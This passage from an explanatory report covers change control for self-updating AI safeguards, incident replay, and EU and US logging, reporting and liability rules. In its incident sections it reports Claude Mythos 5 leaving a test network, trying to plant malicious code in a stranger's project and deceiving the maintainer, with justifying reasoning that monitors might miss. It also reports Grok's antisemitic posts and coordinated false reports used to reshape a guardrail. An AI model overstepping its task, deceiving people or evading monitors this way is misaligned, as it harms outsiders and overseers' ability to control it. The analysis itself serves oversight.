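If a manufacturer changes a device without following its plan, for instance by releasing a retrained model that failed the agreed tests, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in the legal sense. The FDA can then seek to have it seized or to get a court order against its sale. The manufacturer does not have to make every planned change, but it generally has to apply again to change the plan itself.

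The FDA's examples show how narrow the permission can be.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within the agreed margin | The retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to add this to the approved uses |
| Ventilator software | The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition and tests it as planned | The manufacturer retrains it for the same patients but has to judge the results against a different reference standard |

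Although the monitor's new ability is an improvement, the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The ventilator software changed exactly as planned, but the manufacturer also changed the standard for judging whether it was right. The second case matters most for safeguards, because a company that rewrites its safety policy changes that standard too.

### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

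| Information reported about the plan | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| A list of changes | 90% |
| A protocol for making them | 83% |
| A way of notifying users | 74% |
| An impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Of the devices with a way to notify users, 70% used changes to labels or instructions, 33% messages in the device's interface, and 18% release notes. Some items missing from the public documents may be in the confidential plans.

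Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. Some manufacturers may have no significant changes in mind. Others may find it hard to describe a change years ahead in enough detail for the FDA to evaluate it.

At least one manufacturer has published how it used a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The model is "locked", meaning it doesn't learn during use. The manufacturer retrained it and tested it on patients who weren't in the training data. Before release, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

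There appears to be no public record of an authorised device that changes its own model without a person releasing the update. Eglovitch does not say whether any of the 43 plans allow it. The law permits such a device, but the FDA's experience so far offers little evidence that advance approval works for software like the recruitment tool's guardrail.

### American proposals in 2026

A change control plan depends on the manufacturer noticing when an update goes wrong in use. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the draft covers monitoring plans for detecting data drift, a change over time in the data a device receives. The agency does not appear to have finalised it. One of the FDA's priority lists places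 the final version in the second tier, or B-list, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

In 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests that a manufacturer of imaging software might combine automatic alerts for data drift with regular reviews by radiologists.

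In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers products such as a chatbot that gives medical advice. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt the approaches it describes. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

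The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices addresses many problems that also arise with AI safeguards. A device can change when its model, prompts or other components change, and the manufacturer might then have to retest it against set thresholds (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that another company's model can affect what the device refuses, which content policies it applies and how well the manufacturer can control versions. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device and detect updates to the underlying model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

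Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the options for controlling changes, which range from keeping internal records to getting the FDA's authorisation first and include a change control plan. A model developer might also give the FDA a file of information about its model for device manufacturers to rely on. That file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

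By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of device regulators has published its own guidance on change control plans for software, to bring national rules closer together.

### The EU's rules for changed devices

EU device law controls changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and the notified body that certified the device. It has no direct counterpart to the AI Act's concept of "substantial modification".

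The EU's guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, covers devices certified under the EU's older laws. These devices can stay on the market for a limited time if they don't change significantly, and the guidance helps manufacturers decide whether a change, including one to software, is significant. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* stresses that the guidance applies only to those older certificates. A manufacturer can't use it to establish whether a new AI device needs another assessment under the AI Act.

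In 2025, EU advisory bodies published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on devices that fall under both sets of rules. The guidance predates the July 2026 amendment, so manufacturers have to read it alongside the new dates.

The AI Act's exception for predetermined changes resembles the American plan, but the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. The FDA's guidance is much more precise. It covers the list of changes and the protocol, and includes pages of questions. The FDA must also be satisfied about every change before authorising the plan, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a recruitment tool normally carries out its own assessment.

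### A plan for the recruitment guardrail

The software company could write an FDA-style plan for the guardrail in its recruitment tool. The figures in this invented plan are only illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner | The company's head of product safety, by name, and a named deputy |
| Purpose | Ranking outside applicants for jobs as shop managers |
| Changes the software may make alone | "Allow" rules about qualifications, job titles and work samples; "refuse" rules that expire after 72 hours unless the owner confirms them |
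| Changes a person must release | "Allow" rules about an applicant's personal history, including career gaps; any rule that the software can't classify; moving the filter threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Changes outside the plan | Any permission to use information about health, pregnancy or family leave; a different guardrail model; a new purpose; any change to the tests or limits |
| Test for protected information | At most 270 misses in 10,000 requests that contain such information, and at most 50 more than the best version so far |
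| Test with paired applicants | In at least 490 of 500 pairs who differ only in a career break, the two applicants rank within two places of each other |
| Monitoring | An alarm if the share shortlisted among the latest 1,000 applicants with career breaks is three points below the share in the initial assessment |
| Rollback | After an alarm, or if a test fails on a version already in use, the software restores the last sound version within 15 minutes, deletes the new rule and its stored draft, and alerts the owner, who reopens the affected rankings within five working days |
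| Notice and records | A dated notice to the retailer for every new "allow" rule; a copy of each version with its source reports and test results |

The limit of 270 misses comes from an approved miss rate of 3%. If the guardrail misses no more than 270 of 10,000 independent requests, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%. A fast guardrail could complete the test in about two hours. A test of 1,000 requests would be much less useful. The company could allow only about 20 misses for the same confidence, so a guardrail with a true miss rate of 2% would fail the test more than four times in ten.

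The monitoring limit also allows for chance. If the tool normally shortlists 20% of applicants with career breaks, the rate among 1,000 of them would fall by three points or more by chance in about one check in a hundred. A single retailer may need months to receive that many such applications, so the test with paired applicants has to catch most problems before release.

Under this plan, the guardrail could still have drafted the rule that career gaps may be discussed, but an employee would have had to release it. If the software had wrongly filed the rule under "qualifications", the test with paired applicants would probably have stopped it, because that test compares rankings regardless of the rule's wording.

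The plan still protects only the groups somebody thought to test, so a rule that disadvantaged carers or former prisoners might pass. An outside reviewer might notice such a gap, and the retailer could require a review in its contract.

### Where safeguards differ from devices

People change their requests to get past a guardrail, whereas a patient's heartbeat doesn't change in order to defeat a monitor. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they would prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting training data. That question covers unauthorised access, but not five people who send LiSA the same false report, because they are using the system as its designers intended. A plan can require new attacks in every round of tests, but good results against this month's attacks are weak evidence that the guardrail will stop next month's.

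To avoid helping attackers, the company could publish the plan's limits on harm but tell only auditors how many reports it takes to create a rule.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into a plan than the recruitment tool. A device has an intended use, from which the manufacturer can work out what to test and which changes go too far, but people use Claude or ChatGPT for almost anything. The FDA faces the same difficulty with generative AI in medicine. These devices may accept open-ended inputs and perform several tasks, and MedTech Dive notes that the limits of their intended use can be hard to establish.

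A developer could instead write a plan for one safeguard at a time, for example by publishing a maximum miss rate before it narrows a biology filter. Customers would then know what standard the change had to meet, even if the developer kept the test questions secret.

Disagreement about the right answer is a deeper problem. Even in medicine, the reference standard that a device is tested against, such as a panel of doctors' diagnoses, may contain errors, and the FDA asks manufacturers whether those errors are independent of the device's own. For a guardrail, the reference standard is the safety policy. Reasonable people disagree about what that policy should be, including whether a hiring tool should mention career gaps, and no experiment can settle such disagreements.

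The ventilator example suggests that the plan can cover changes that make the guardrail better at applying its policy, such as recognising pregnancy in a language it used to misread. A change to the policy itself alters the standard for judging the guardrail, so it should go to a person with authority over the policy. This distinction is hard to apply because self-updating safeguards often mix the two kinds of change. The recruiters, for example, thought they were reporting mistakes, but the guardrail turned their reports into a new policy.

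Sangfor's system can produce a new guardrail within a day, and a change control plan wouldn't delay it, because the regulator would approve the plan before the threat appeared. The FDA's guidance even allows for devices that update continuously. But threats that nobody foresaw could still cause delays. If Sangfor's plan had listed only known kinds of attack, it would not have covered an update against gambling requests, and a bank's customers might have waited weeks for a new authorisation.

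The temporary "refuse" rules in the recruitment plan are meant for such emergencies. They have to expire because an overly strict rule can also treat applicants unfairly.

### Limits and a named owner

A company could reply that a plan is worth having even if it can't be used to predict attacks or settle disputes about policy. An investigator can check whether a particular version was within the plan's limits, instead of arguing afterwards about what the company should have allowed. The limits also give the company's staff a reason to stop an update that customers are demanding.

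A plan can also make a person answerable for changes that nobody reads. FDA rules already require device manufacturers to review, approve and document design changes. The head of product safety at the software company would approve in advance the kinds of rule the guardrail could write, the tests and the rollback procedure, but not each individual rule. If the tests left out applicants with career breaks, the company could not blame the omission on the software.

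This reply is convincing for the recruitment tool, which has a narrow purpose and harms the company can measure, but less so for a whole chatbot, where limits broad enough to cover every use would be too vague to test.

A plan's force also depends on the penalty for ignoring it. A device manufacturer that departs from its plan risks losing the right to sell the device, but a company that writes a voluntary plan for a guardrail may risk only embarrassment. The company could make its plan enforceable by including it in its customer contracts. A large frontier developer in California could also include the plan in its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, but this would work only for safeguards against catastrophic risks.

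## Tracing the cause of an incident

An investigator can use the limits in a change control plan only if the company can show which safeguard version was running when the harm occurred. For the recruitment tool, this requires records from several companies, because each controls a different part and the guardrail can change overnight.

### What an investigator has to recover

Suppose a woman applies to the retailer after an 18-month career break and doesn't reach the shortlist. She complains, and an investigator tries to reconstruct the decision.

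| Record | Why it matters | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | A general model name can refer to several versions over time | The hosting company; the software company too, if it logged the name returned with each answer |
| System prompt | One added line can change what the model looks for | The software company |
| Filter version | A retrained filter can decide differently at the same setting | The filter's supplier |
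| Thresholds | The same filter blocks more or less at a different setting | The software company, or the retailer if it can adjust them |
| Rules retrieved for this request | The guardrail applies only the rules that seem relevant | The log of the retailer's copy |
| Feedback that produced each rule | It shows who reported a problem, and which cases they had in mind | The guardrail supplier or the retailer |

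The investigator also needs every application in the batch, because an applicant's rank depends on who else applied.

People are most likely to overlook the retrieved rules. A complete copy of the guardrail's memory shows which rules existed that day, but the guardrail may have retrieved different ones for two applications processed in the same minute. Repeating the lookup later works only if the retrieval software hasn't changed. Logging the identifiers of the retrieved rules with each request is safer.

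This doesn't have to take much storage. The company can save each safeguard version once and log only its identifier with each request.

Investigators also have to find the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August 2026 the company found the fourth case, from January, among them. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious.

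### Replay

In a replay, the investigator runs the same request many times under the old safeguard version and many times under the new one, keeping everything else the same. A single run of each would show little, because answers vary between runs. The investigator also has to switch off automatic updating, because an update could add new rules to the guardrail during the replay.

Suppose the old version leads to harm in 3 of 100 runs and the new version in 41 of 100. About three harmful results would have been expected without the change, so it accounts for the other 38:

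share of later harm due to the change = (41 − 3) ÷ 41 ≈ 93%

There is roughly a 93% chance that the old version would have avoided any given harmful decision made by the new one. This assumes that the change prevented no harm. If it did prevent some, 93% is a minimum. For example, if the new version prevented all three of the old version's harms, then the change caused all 41 of the new ones.

With 100 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the share is about 77% to 98%. With 1,000 runs of each and the same rates, it narrows to about 90% to 95%.

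The result depends heavily on how often the old version caused harm.

| Harm under the old version | Harm under the new version | Share due to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 93% |
| 20 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 51% |
| 30 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 27% |

In the last row, the change made harm more common, but any particular harm would probably have happened anyway.

The share of misses attributed to updates also depends on which old version investigators use for comparison. In the example of the guardrail whose miss rate rose from 2% to 6% over ten updates, the rate rose by 0.4 percentage points per update. If investigators compare the current version with the one just before the last update, they attribute 7% of the current misses to that update (0.4 ÷ 6). If they compare it with the original, they attribute 67% to all ten updates together (4 ÷ 6). A supplier that reported only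 the 7% figure would describe the last update accurately but hide most of the decline.

### Where replay fails

Suppose that in the week the guardrail acquired its career-gap rule, the software company also added an instruction to the system prompt to favour recent experience. The investigator tests all four combinations of the old and new guardrail with the old and new prompt.

| Version | Harmful runs out of 100 |
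|---|---|
| Neither change | 3 |
| Career-gap rule only | 3 |
| New prompt only | 3 |
| Both changes | 41 |

Undoing either change prevents 38 of the 41 harms, so the formula assigns 93% of the harm to the rule and also 93% to the prompt. The investigator can establish that the harm required both changes, but further replays will not show how to divide the blame between the company that edited the prompt and the supplier whose guardrail generated the rule.

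The opposite case, in which either of two changes alone leads to 41 harmful runs and so do both together, is easier to miss. Undoing one change makes no difference, so the formula assigns 0% to each, although together they caused nearly all the harm. An investigator can avoid this mistake by testing every combination, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations, which take more than 100,000 runs at 100 runs each.

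Investigators can't always replay an incident. AdaptiveGuard's operator may have overwritten the old weights, for example, or the hosting company may have retired the underlying model. An investigator could substitute a similar model for the retired one, but then couldn't separate the effect of the safeguard change from the effect of switching models.

Agents create another problem because they act on the outside world. An investigator can't ask the same strangers to receive the same emails again, so someone has to simulate their replies, and the model may detect that they are simulated.

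### Replaying the career-gap rule

Suppose the companies kept every record of the rejected applicant's case. The log shows that the guardrail retrieved the career-gap rule. The investigator reruns the whole batch of applications 100 times with the rule and 100 times without it. The applicant misses the shortlist in 41 of the runs with the rule and in 3 of the runs without it. The rule therefore very probably caused her real rejection.

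Next, the investigator keeps the rule but fills the gap in her employment history. If she now misses the shortlist in only four runs, the model was reacting to the career break and not to something else the rule affected.

In this example, the source reports show that the rule came from five recruiters' complaints, none of which mentioned pregnancy. The rule passed its test because the test included no applicants with career breaks.

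By this point the technical cause is mostly known, but three companies could have prevented the harm. The guardrail supplier decided how many reports a rule needed, the software company chose the test, and the retailer could have noticed that fewer women returning from leave were getting interviews. A replay can't show which of them should have acted or who owes the applicant compensation.

### Grok in May and July 2025

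Outsiders rarely have anything like this record. After Grok's posts about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI said someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, the social network, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Outsiders could see that Grok raised the subject in reply to unrelated questions, which is consistent with an instruction sent with every request. But they had no official copy of the earlier prompt and couldn't check who had edited it or how that person had avoided review. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

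On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed code that ran before a request reached the model. The company said an update had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, and was active for 16 hours. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines through ablations, which remove parts of the instructions to see what changes. This is a form of replay, but xAI gave no figures in its explanation.

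Outsiders could check more in July than in May because xAI had published Grok's system prompt. They could see that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it removed the line after the scandal began. But they couldn't inspect the code that xAI blamed, which contained other instructions, so they couldn't test whether the published line, the hidden instructions or the two together had caused the posts.

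### Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated a more serious case in its own laboratory. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to solve a cybersecurity puzzle on a simulated network, but it went onto the real internet, tried to add malicious code to a stranger's software project and deceived the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

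To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and allowed internet access. The safeguard configuration was therefore known, and nobody had changed it without permission. The remaining dispute was over how much of the behaviour came from the test conditions and how much from the model.

UK AISI said it had partly caused the incident itself. It had not built real-time monitoring for the tests, and had not reconsidered the risk of internet access as models became more capable. It also never told Mythos 5 to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which could have pushed the model towards worse methods. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the information it needed, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

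Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes this incident, and others from the same summer, to both the set-up and the models. It cites poor operational security, the models' "motivated reasoning" (interpreting evidence so that they could carry on with what they were doing) and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

In October, Anthropic and AISI both published replays of the incident, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. Anthropic's replays are in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and AISI's are in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). Anthropic's figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

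| Who ran it, and from where | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in the run | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, early in the run | Added a thought to the model's reasoning that it might harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | Made clear that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
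| AISI, just before the model submitted its code | Made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test | Carried on in every observed run, even with all 16 |
| AISI, same point | Made the 16 edits and added an explicit instruction not to attack | Carried on in 3 of 25 runs |

The replay formula gives very different results depending on where the replay starts. Early in the run, the absence of a thought about harm accounts for 84% of the attacks ((83 − 13) ÷ 83). Once the attack was under way, only 3% of the cases in which the model continued can be attributed to its not knowing that the developers were real ((98 − 95) ÷ 98). Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up. The comparison is rough because the edits weren't identical, but an investigator who started every replay late would conclude that evidence about real victims hardly mattered, and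 would miss the stage at which a thought about harm could have prevented most attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues also paused the model and asked it about the maintainer. With enough edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Asking a model about an incident afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out why it acted.

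The record of a model's reasoning can also mislead. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. All of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring software would probably have missed similar behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look justified. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports AISI's warning that the evidence doesn't show whether such reasoning caused the attack or only excused a plan the model was already following.

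AISI had no access to the training process, so it could not test the deeper explanation that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. Anthropic, which did have access, deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn a reward by cheating, and found that the model became willing to attack simulated outside systems. The experiment shows that faulty training can produce such behaviour, but not how much it contributed to this incident.

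Anthropic and AISI also interpret the newer models' behaviour differently. In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack at most 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. AISI had to exclude OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from its replays because the model recognised the simulation so often. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, it described its tools' results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

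Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's claim that the missing safeguards, as used on Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This is plausible, since they are designed to detect cyberattacks. To check the claim, an outsider would need the transcript and the classifiers as they stood in July, and would have to establish whether the system would have blocked the action or only reported it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is due to review the incident independently with access to the transcripts.

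### The duty to keep logs

AISI and Anthropic could run these experiments because they had detailed transcripts. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring after the sale. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty for the logs they control. For recruitment tools, these duties take effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

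Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't explicitly require a recruitment tool to log its system prompt, its filter thresholds or the rules retrieved for each request. A provider might therefore record only the time, the application and the resulting rank, and argue that it had complied. That argument would be weak for a tool with a self-updating guardrail, because a learned rule can amount to a substantial modification. Still, the Act would be clearer if it listed the prompt, thresholds and retrieved rules among the required records.

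Six months can also be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a company that deleted transcripts after six months would have lost them by then. A rejected applicant may need even longer to learn that other women with career breaks had the same experience. The provider could reduce the privacy risk of longer storage by deleting most applications on schedule but keeping the safeguard versions, which contain far less personal information. It would also have to remove personal details from the user reports that each rule is based on.

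### Preserving the evidence

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool may qualify. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause, the provider must tell the authorities first.

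A self-updating guardrail can destroy this evidence without anyone deciding to. The night after the applicant's complaint, it might merge the career-gap rule with another or rewrite it in response to new reports. The wording of Article 73 restricts the provider's investigation, so the provider could argue that an ordinary nightly update isn't covered. An authority might answer that the provider failed in its duty to investigate and cooperate if it knew about the incident and left the updates running. The argument against the provider would be much stronger if its staff had started testing fixes on the live system.

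A repair can also erase evidence of what caused an incident. The rollback in the invented plan for the recruitment guardrail protects the next applicants, but it would erase the main piece of evidence if the plan did not also require a copy of every version. The software should therefore save a sealed copy of the model name, prompts, filters, thresholds, rules and source reports before it changes anything. The provider can then repair the live system, notify the authority and investigate using the copy.

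### Reporting deadlines

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
| EU Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | 15 days for most serious harm; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office |
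| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act (frontier models, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The state's new AI office |

The deadlines in Article 73 are upper limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the software company reran the applicant's case and got the 93% result, it would have very little reason to wait. Refusing to rerun the case could delay the report only briefly, because the 15 days count from when the company learned of the incident.

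Investigators usually need more time to explain an incident fully than a first report allows. AISI detected the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July, published its first report a week later and its detailed analysis 87 days after detection. Article 73 allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report. The Code of Practice asks a company to update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It also asks the company to analyse the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and to keep its records for at least five years.

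Some well-documented incidents may not meet any of these definitions. California's SB 53 mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its own developer. Nobody was injured in the AISI tests, and Mythos 5 deceived a stranger rather than its developer, so the law probably would not have required a report, though AISI published one voluntarily.

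### The Commission's questions

In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a report by the news site Rapporteur, says the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

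Those questions would give the Commission a useful overview, but a company could answer all of them without providing the records needed to test its explanation. For example, it could blame a faulty test environment and describe the repair. To check that account, the Commission would need to ask for the transcripts, the exact safeguard configuration and access to the model snapshot, and have someone independent run the replays.

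In the same issue, Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that makes a similar point about the rules for the most powerful models. Its signatories, including the researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

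## Which company holds the duties and who pays for harm

Once the cause of a harm is known, a regulator still has to decide whom to fine, and the rejected applicant has to decide whom to sue. The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company can change roles by changing the product. Compensation depends on other laws, most of which base liability on who caused the harm or controlled the product. A company's compliance with the Act therefore doesn't determine whether it has to compensate the applicant.

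### When a customer becomes the provider

The software company sells the recruitment tool under its own name, so it is the provider. The retailer, as deployer, has lighter duties. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
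- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A retailer that put its own logo on the recruitment tool would become the provider, although a contract could leave the duties with someone else, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. Article 25 does not provide this exception in the other two cases.

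A company can easily change a system's purpose by accident. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that an HR department becomes a provider as soon as it uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr is less certain about a milder case, where staff rank candidates themselves but have a chatbot summarise CVs or compare skills. He warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The line is hard to draw because a summary that omits five years of relevant work can determine a candidate's rank even when staff do the ranking.

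AI agents make this harder. An AI office assistant might start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task, although nobody asked it to. Article 25 assumes that somebody changed the system's purpose, and Schnurr thinks it fits such agents badly.

### What the first provider still owes

The original provider stops being the provider of the system the other company changed, but it must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and help needed for a conformity assessment. If the retailer replaced the tool's guardrail and so became the provider, it could reasonably ask the software company for its test results and risk assessment. It is unsettled how much the software company would have to hand over and how far it could protect its trade secrets.

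This duty doesn't arise if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't specify what form this restriction should take or whether the provider must support it with technical barriers. He also finds no direct duty on the company making the change to tell the original provider, so the software company might first hear of the new guardrail when the retailer asks for documents.

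### Written agreements with suppliers

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the companies in the AI supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A guardrail supplier doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) likewise observes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's roles suggest.

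Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* reproduces the Act's explanation, which mentions suppliers involved in retraining, testing and evaluation. At least on the face of the text, a supplier can't avoid this duty by forbidding high-risk uses, because Article 25(4) contains no exemption like the one for original providers.

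The Act doesn't say what the agreement should contain. For a guardrail that learns, the software company would need at least the following:

- access to every learned rule and the reports behind it;
- notice before the supplier changes the model that drafts the rules;
- the power to hold back or reverse an update;
- a copy of every safeguard version, kept for as long as someone might bring a claim.

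A small software company may struggle to get these terms from a large supplier. Article 25(4) exempts people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads an open-source guardrail may therefore have nobody to sign an agreement with, in which case it has to do the testing itself.

### The deployer's duties

The retailer has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the tool and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool. The security company WitnessAI stresses that the people overseeing the system need training, competence and authority, and that a company keeps these duties when it buys a product from a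 vendor.

The retailer is also the company most likely to notice the harm. Its managers can count how many women returning from leave get interviews, while the software company may see only scores. But a recruiter who isn't allowed to question the ranking, or who has thirty seconds for each application, can't provide the oversight Article 26 requires.

### Did the recruiters modify the tool?

If the learned career-gap rule was a substantial modification and the retailer "made" it, the retailer became the provider and should have carried out a conformity assessment.

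There is a reasonable case that the retailer modified the tool. The recruiters acted as its employees, and the guardrail would not have written the rule without their reports. They used a feature designed to change how the tool behaves, and only the retailer's copy changed. The Act's definition does not require a modifier to write code. Schnurr treats adjustments that HR staff make through a vendor's settings as possible substantial modifications, and a "wrongly blocked" button is arguably another setting.

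However, a manager who moves a cut-off knows what will change, whereas the recruiters only reported individual cases, and each of them may have been right about their own case. The software company chose a guardrail that learns, switched the learning on and decided what test a new rule had to pass. The Act also makes the provider responsible for planning learned changes and controlling feedback loops. It would be perverse if reporting problems turned a deployer into the provider, because Article 26 requires deployers to report risks, and companies would tell their staff to stop using the report button.

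The stronger argument is that the retailer is not the modifier. That argument would weaken if the retailer had told recruiters to submit matching reports to get the rule, or had ignored the software company's instructions and lowered the number of reports needed. An intermediate case would be a manager who urges staff to report every blocked comment about career gaps because the blocks slow down hiring. A court would then have to decide whether the manager was reporting faults or setting policy.

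### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

The developer of the tool's underlying model has separate duties, such as documenting the model, that apply to the model itself and not to products built on it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a model provider too if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Act itself doesn't specify when this happens.

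Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains the guidelines' main indicator:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Editing a system prompt or moving a filter's threshold uses no training compute. Retraining a guardrail uses a little, but on a separate, much smaller model. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. For a guardrail with 1.7 billion weights and 2,740 examples of 500 tokens each, one pass through the data takes:

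6 × 1.7 billion × 1.37 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

That is about 240 million times below the threshold. A company could remove every filter around a model without coming any closer to it.

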